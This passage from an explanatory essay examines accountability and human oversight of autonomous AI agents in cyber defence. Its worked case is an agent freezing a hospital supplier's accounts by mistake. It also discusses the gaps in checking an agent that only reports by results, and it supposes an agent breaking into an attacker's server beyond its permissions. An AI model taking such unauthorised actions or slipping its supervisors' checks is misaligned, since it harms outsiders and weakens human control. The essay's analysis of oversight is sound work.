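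Employers may not provide this training unprompted. The professional association ISACA (2025) found that only 29% of enterprises trained staff from other fields to move into security roles, down from 41% a year earlier.

### Does every skill need keeping?

Losing a human skill may matter even if the machine does the task better and is always available, because an unsupervised AI could make its own mistakes on a massive scale. One expert made this point about the colonoscopy study for the Science Media Centre, after summarising the opposing view as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

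Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate in colonoscopies by 8.1 percentage points. If using AI also lowers doctors' detection rate by 6 points when they work without it, a rough calculation suggests they find more growths overall as long as they use AI in more than about 43% of examinations (6 / 14.1). The true threshold may be higher, because the trials would overstate what AI adds if their doctors had become used to it and did worse without it.

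Defensive software normally runs all the time, which seems to strengthen the case for letting analysts' skills lapse. Suppose that, without AI, practised analysts catch 80% of attacks and unpractised ones catch 60%. If the software is unavailable at random 1% of the time, an unpractised team would miss only an extra 0.2% of all attacks (20% of 1%). Spending an eighth of the team's time on practice to prevent that would be hard to justify.

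But attackers can choose when to strike. One who can disable the software, or who knows a technique it misses, will attack when it can't help, and then the full 20-point difference applies. A faulty update could also remove the software from every machine at once. It therefore seems sensible to let some skills fade, such as writing log searches from memory, but to keep enough people who can trace an intruder, isolate machines and restore services without AI, even if they are slower than the software.

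### Supervising a better analyst

Bainbridge also noticed that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than people, and then asks people to check that it is doing the job well. Practice can't solve this problem if the AI is better than even the best-trained analyst.

People already supervise others who are more skilled than they are. A hospital manager can't operate on a heart but can compare how often different surgeons' patients die and ask another surgeon to review a case. A security manager could likewise judge an AI agent by its results, such as how often it disconnects the wrong machine or whether its patch stops the exploit. The manager also decides what the company is trying to protect, including whether payroll matters more than an online shop, because an agent's skill at finding intruders doesn't entitle it to make that choice.

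Judging an agent by its results works least well for missed attacks, because when it reports nothing, it may have overlooked an intruder. Supervisors can plant intrusions to see whether the agent finds them, but an agent could catch everything human testers devise and still miss an attack designed by a more capable AI. Using another AI to design the tests helps, but somebody then has to judge that system too. Rod Soto, a Splunk engineer whom Yang quotes, warns that when agents supervise other agents, oversight can "grow beyond human reach" unless organisations set clear policies and fixed points for human review.

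People can keep authority over an automated defence system without understanding every decision it makes. They can restrict what it can access, compare its decisions with those of independent systems, and withdraw its permissions when the results are bad. These controls are easier to apply to actions that people can observe and undo. When the system proposes an irreversible action for reasons nobody can check, its supervisors can judge the proposal only by the system's record, and a good record on ordinary cases may not predict how well it handles this one.

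## Who answers for an automated defensive action?

Suppose a company that supplies surgical kits to nine hospitals has an AI agent defending its network. At 2:10 one Sunday morning, the agent detects six accounts copying the whole customer database, which looks like theft, and freezes them. But the accounts belong to the ordering system, which is running a new kind of stock count. None of the hospitals can order anything until the company restores the accounts at 7:40, and three hospitals postpone operations.

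Answering for the freeze could mean explaining it, losing a job over it or paying for the damage. Who should do each of these depends on what each party knew and could have changed.

| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst on duty | The agent had frozen six accounts and reported a theft | Could lift the freeze, but had no list of what the accounts were for |
| Manager who set the limits | The agent could freeze any account without asking, and a colleague had asked for the ordering system to be exempt | Could have exempted those accounts weeks earlier |
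| The company | Its operations staff had scheduled the stock count | Could have connected their schedule to the agent, or put a second person on the night shift |
| Vendor of the agent | Two other customers had reported the same mistake | Could have warned everyone else or fixed the fault |
| Cloud provider hosting the accounts | It had received a valid command to freeze them | Very little |

The analyst bears some of the blame, because one call to the operations staff during those five and a half hours would have revealed the stock count. But the manager, the company and the vendor could each have prevented the freeze at a time when nobody was in a hurry. The manager and the vendor seem to have the most to explain, because the manager had received a specific warning and the vendor knew about a fault that its customers couldn't see.

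Small changes to the facts would change that judgement. If the vendor had warned every customer and the manager had ignored the warning, the vendor would have much less to answer for. If the manager had asked for the exemption and the directors had refused, the directors would bear more of the responsibility. Even the cloud provider would have something to explain if it had been an hour late in delivering the log entry that named the stock count. An investigator could establish many of these facts from the kind of tamper-evident records that SecODD requires, but would learn of the colleague's request only if somebody had kept the email.

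### Blaming the nearest person

In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame when the system fails, despite having had little control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blamed on operator error. A light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that a valve was closed. But it meant only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, and the valve was stuck open.

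The supplier's analyst is in a similar position. An incident report could truthfully record that "the analyst did not reverse the freeze", and the company might then retrain the analyst. But the rule, the missing schedule and the vendor's fault would remain, so another analyst would probably make the same mistake after the next stock count.

In *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, Wilson and Donnelly describe human operators of autonomous weapons as a "liability shield". They go further than Elish and argue that it is impossible to assign responsibility when an autonomous cyber weapon cuts a hospital's power by mistake, because software can't have a guilty mind, its developers can't foresee everything it will do, and commanders can plead that they trusted a system they didn't understand.

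That conclusion is too strong for the supplier's case. Serious crimes often require intent, but a claim of negligence generally depends on whether somebody took reasonable care. Nobody in the table meant harm, but at least three of those listed were arguably careless. There are therefore people to hold responsible, although dividing the responsibility among them would be hard.

People higher up can also be blamed for decisions they didn't really make. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli describes a commander whose autonomous system acts before anyone can intervene. The commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". The supplier's manager could end up in this position after signing a rule for an agent if the vendor then changed the model every month. The signature alone wouldn't satisfy the tracing condition.

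But Elish's idea can excuse too much if people apply it to every operator. It would be fair to blame the analyst if they had been given a list of critical accounts, a phone number to call and permission to lift the freeze, but had gone to sleep instead.

### Does the EU AI Act require human oversight?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It would not apply to the supplier's agent and probably won't apply to most automated cyber defence.

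The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says the supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, stop the system in a safe state, and stay aware of automation bias. These abilities would have helped the analyst, who could reverse the freeze but didn't understand what it affected. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, although two people must confirm some biometric identifications.

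But all this covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Defensive software could fall into that class as a "safety component" of critical infrastructure. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, three conditions must all hold:

- The system is a safety component.
- It helps to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
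- A government has designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity".

Health care isn't on that list of sectors, so a hospital supplier's agent doesn't meet the second condition. Defensive software in the listed sectors usually doesn't meet the first because of recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. Under the recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

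In an example on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, software that monitors an electricity grid's communications for intruders and alerts security staff isn't high-risk. But software that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data is high-risk if it is meant to support critical decisions, such as whether to shut something down. Two programs could therefore detect the same attack on the same grid, with only one of them classed as high-risk.

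The Commission's example doesn't cover the hardest case, an agent that could disconnect the systems that control the grid and might cause a blackout by mistake. The software in the example only sends alerts and is separate from those systems. Recitals guide how courts read a law but can't override its articles, and a new article supports the opposite reading. Article 6(1b), among the July 2026 amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), counts an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A court would have to decide whether that includes an agent built only for cybersecurity. The provision doesn't apply until August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

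Defensive software can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, if the law requires an independent body to assess that product. Recital 55's exclusion doesn't cover these products. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explicitly include cybersecurity components whose failure could endanger people or property, but not those whose failure could cause only financial loss.

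| Defensive system | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| Agent that freezes accounts at a hospital supplier | No |
| Software that alerts staff to intruders on a grid's network | No |
| Agent that can disconnect a grid's control systems | Unclear, though the Commission's reading of recital 55 suggests not |
| Security software in a medical device that could stop the device working | Probably, if the device needs independent assessment |

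Article 14 hasn't taken effect yet, even for the systems it covers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* page, it will apply to infrastructure from December 2, 2027 and to products from August 2, 2028. McCann FitzGerald adds that infrastructure systems already in use by the 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. It also says that the authority has until August 2030 to comply. It isn't obvious whether replacing the AI model inside an agent would count as a significant change.

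The vendor also has some influence over the classification. Whether a system has a safety function depends on its intended purpose, which the draft guidelines determine from the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material. A vendor could keep an agent out of the high-risk class by describing it only as a security tool, at least if its failure wouldn't endanger anyone.

Article 14 governs how providers build systems, not who pays when one fails. For the supplier, that would depend mostly on its contracts with the hospitals and the vendor, and on national law. A patient harmed by a postponed operation might have a separate claim. The EU's 2024 directive on defective products, which member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt, treats software as a product. It lets individuals claim for injury but doesn't let companies claim for lost business.

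### What American and British policy requires

The US Department of Defense's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the version issued in January 2023 doesn't apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", whether defensive or offensive.

The exception was probably still in force in the summer of 2026. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions, which suggests that nobody had replaced them by then. Oktenli's essay discusses autonomous cyber tools and drones together and cites the directive's requirement for human judgement, but that requirement applies only to the drones. He is right that the directive also lacks a mechanism for enforcing human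 judgement. Congress has told the department to develop standard ways of assessing AI models, which might eventually help with both problems.

Civilian guidance in the US is mostly voluntary. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, from December 2025, covers using AI for defence, protecting AI systems and resisting AI-enabled attacks. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a policy paper from Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, finds a gap in two older NIST frameworks. The AI risk framework assumes investigators can trace each action to somebody who decided on it at the time, and the cybersecurity framework assumes operators coordinate step by step.

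They find the same assumption in the G7's and OECD's principles on AI, and conclude that automated defence leaves accountability ambiguous. That is partly true, but the law has long dealt with unattended machines. If a machine starts a fire in an empty factory, investigators ask who installed and maintained it. They could ask the same about the supplier's agent. Their work would be harder because the agent chose its own action, and the vendor may have changed its behaviour since the company tested it.

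The Five Eyes countries' guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, creates no legal duty, but a court might consider it when deciding what a careful company would have done. If the supplier had ignored official warnings about excessive privileges and given its agent power over every account for convenience, it would look careless.

Governments are promoting the technology. Britain's planned Cyber Shield may include agents that act without human intervention, although Dave Chismon of the NCSC wants a human to answer for each defensive action. The agency has not explained who that would be when an agent acts alone, so civil servants on duty have good reason to worry that they will be blamed for actions they had little control over.

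### Acting on other people's computers

The supplier's agent froze accounts that the company had the right to freeze. Suppose instead that the database really had been stolen, and the agent had traced it to an outside server, broken into that server and deleted the copy. The company would have rights over the data but no permission to enter the server. America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both make unauthorised access a crime, and neither gives victims a general right to break into an attacker's machine.

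Both laws depend on what a person intended, which could make prosecution difficult if the agent had chosen this step itself. Prosecution would be easier if the manager had told it to "recover stolen data by any means". A company can avoid most of this uncertainty by blocking its agent from logging in to any system the company has no permission to change. Renting from a cloud provider doesn't cause a problem, because the contract gives the customer permission to manage its own accounts.

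Attackers often work through computers they have taken over, so the outside server might belong to another victim. An agent that identified the attacker's machine correctly 95% of the time would still damage an innocent party's computer once in 20 attempts. A person might make the same mistake, but would have more time to ask the server's owner or the police before acting.

Actions on a company's own network can hurt outsiders too, as the frozen accounts hurt the hospitals. The company then has to show that it took reasonable care. Breaking into someone else's server can be illegal even if it does no damage.

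Mistakes that affect another country could also provoke retaliation. Yazdinejad and colleagues give the example of a power grid whose defences isolate a substation or reroute traffic, disrupting the grid across the border. The neighbouring government might mistake this automated response for a hostile act. UN discussions of cyber conflict deal mainly with deliberate acts by states, but private companies run many of these grids. The neighbouring government would have to decide, possibly during a blackout, whether to complain to the company or to the company's government.

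Automated responses on both sides would make this worse. If each side's software reacted to the other's last move within two seconds, the two sides could exchange 300 moves in the ten minutes it took to wake an official. Wilson and Donnelly call such conflicts "flash wars", and acknowledge that fully autonomous warfare between AI systems isn't possible yet. A rule that defensive agents may act only on their owner's systems would prevent the most provocative moves, but the substation example shows it wouldn't prevent all of them.

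### Four principles from the Balsillie paper

Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that when a system must respond within milliseconds to operate safely, people have to exercise their authority while designing it. They propose four principles for governments, each with its own tests.

1. **Bounded autonomy.** The operator publishes an "autonomy envelope", much like SecODD's operating envelope, with permitted actions, forbidden targets, time limits and a safe state for failures. An envelope fails if it omits a class of action or if auditors can't trace each action to an approved policy.
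2. **Escalation thresholds.** The system must ask a person, or switch to a mode with fewer powers, when an action becomes too risky. Regulators would look at how often it asks unnecessarily and how often it fails to ask.
3. **Auditability.** Protected logs connect each event to the data the system received, its assessment and its action, and record which version of the model was running. Outsiders must be able to reconstruct what happened, because nobody could have followed it live.
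4. **Cross-border coordination.** Operators notify neighbours whom an action may affect, and agree on terms, standards and channels beforehand. The tests include how quickly a notification arrives.

The paper expresses the second principle as a rule:

escalate if t > T, or confidence < τ_C, or risk > τ_R, or externality > τ_X

Here t is presumably how long the system has been acting alone, and externality is the effect on outsiders. T and the three values of τ are the thresholds. The last condition could have prevented the lost morning at the supplier's hospitals, since freezing the ordering system affected nine of them. It would have worked only if the agent had data showing that hospitals depended on those six accounts, and if the person reviewing its request had known about the stock count.

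Yazdinejad and colleagues leave the threshold values to operators and regulators. The choice matters because any one of the four conditions is enough to trigger a request. If each condition applied to 5% of actions, independently of the others, about 18.5% of actions would need human review (1 − 0.95⁴). A system that proposes 600 actions an hour would then make about 111 requests an hour, nearly twice what four reviewers can handle at four minutes per request. Looser thresholds would reduce the queue but let more harmful actions through.

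The principles also conflict in places. For example, the paper lists deception, such as luring an intruder into a decoy system, both among the actions that an envelope might permit automatically and among those that should trigger escalation. An operator could resolve this by permitting simple decoys and requiring escalation for anything more elaborate, but the paper doesn't make this distinction.

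It also doesn't settle what should happen if nobody answers a request. The system would fall back to its mode with fewer powers, which protects outsiders from its mistakes but may leave an intruder free to continue. In the paper's smart grid example, either a false alarm or a missed attack could cut off the power. Somebody has to decide which risk to accept, and the principles don't assign that decision to the operator, the regulator or the customers who would lose electricity.

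The largest omission is liability. Yazdinejad and colleagues observe that responsibility becomes spread across designers, operators, vendors and owners, but they don't propose how to divide it. Good logs would show that the supplier's agent froze the accounts, which rule allowed it to and which version of the model misread the stock count. But a court or regulator would still need a standard of care to decide whether the vendor should have fixed the fault sooner or the manager should have granted the exemption. Similarly, under the fourth principle, the operator of a neighbouring grid would learn quickly that an automated defence had disrupted it, but the principle gives the operator no veto over such actions and no right to compensation.
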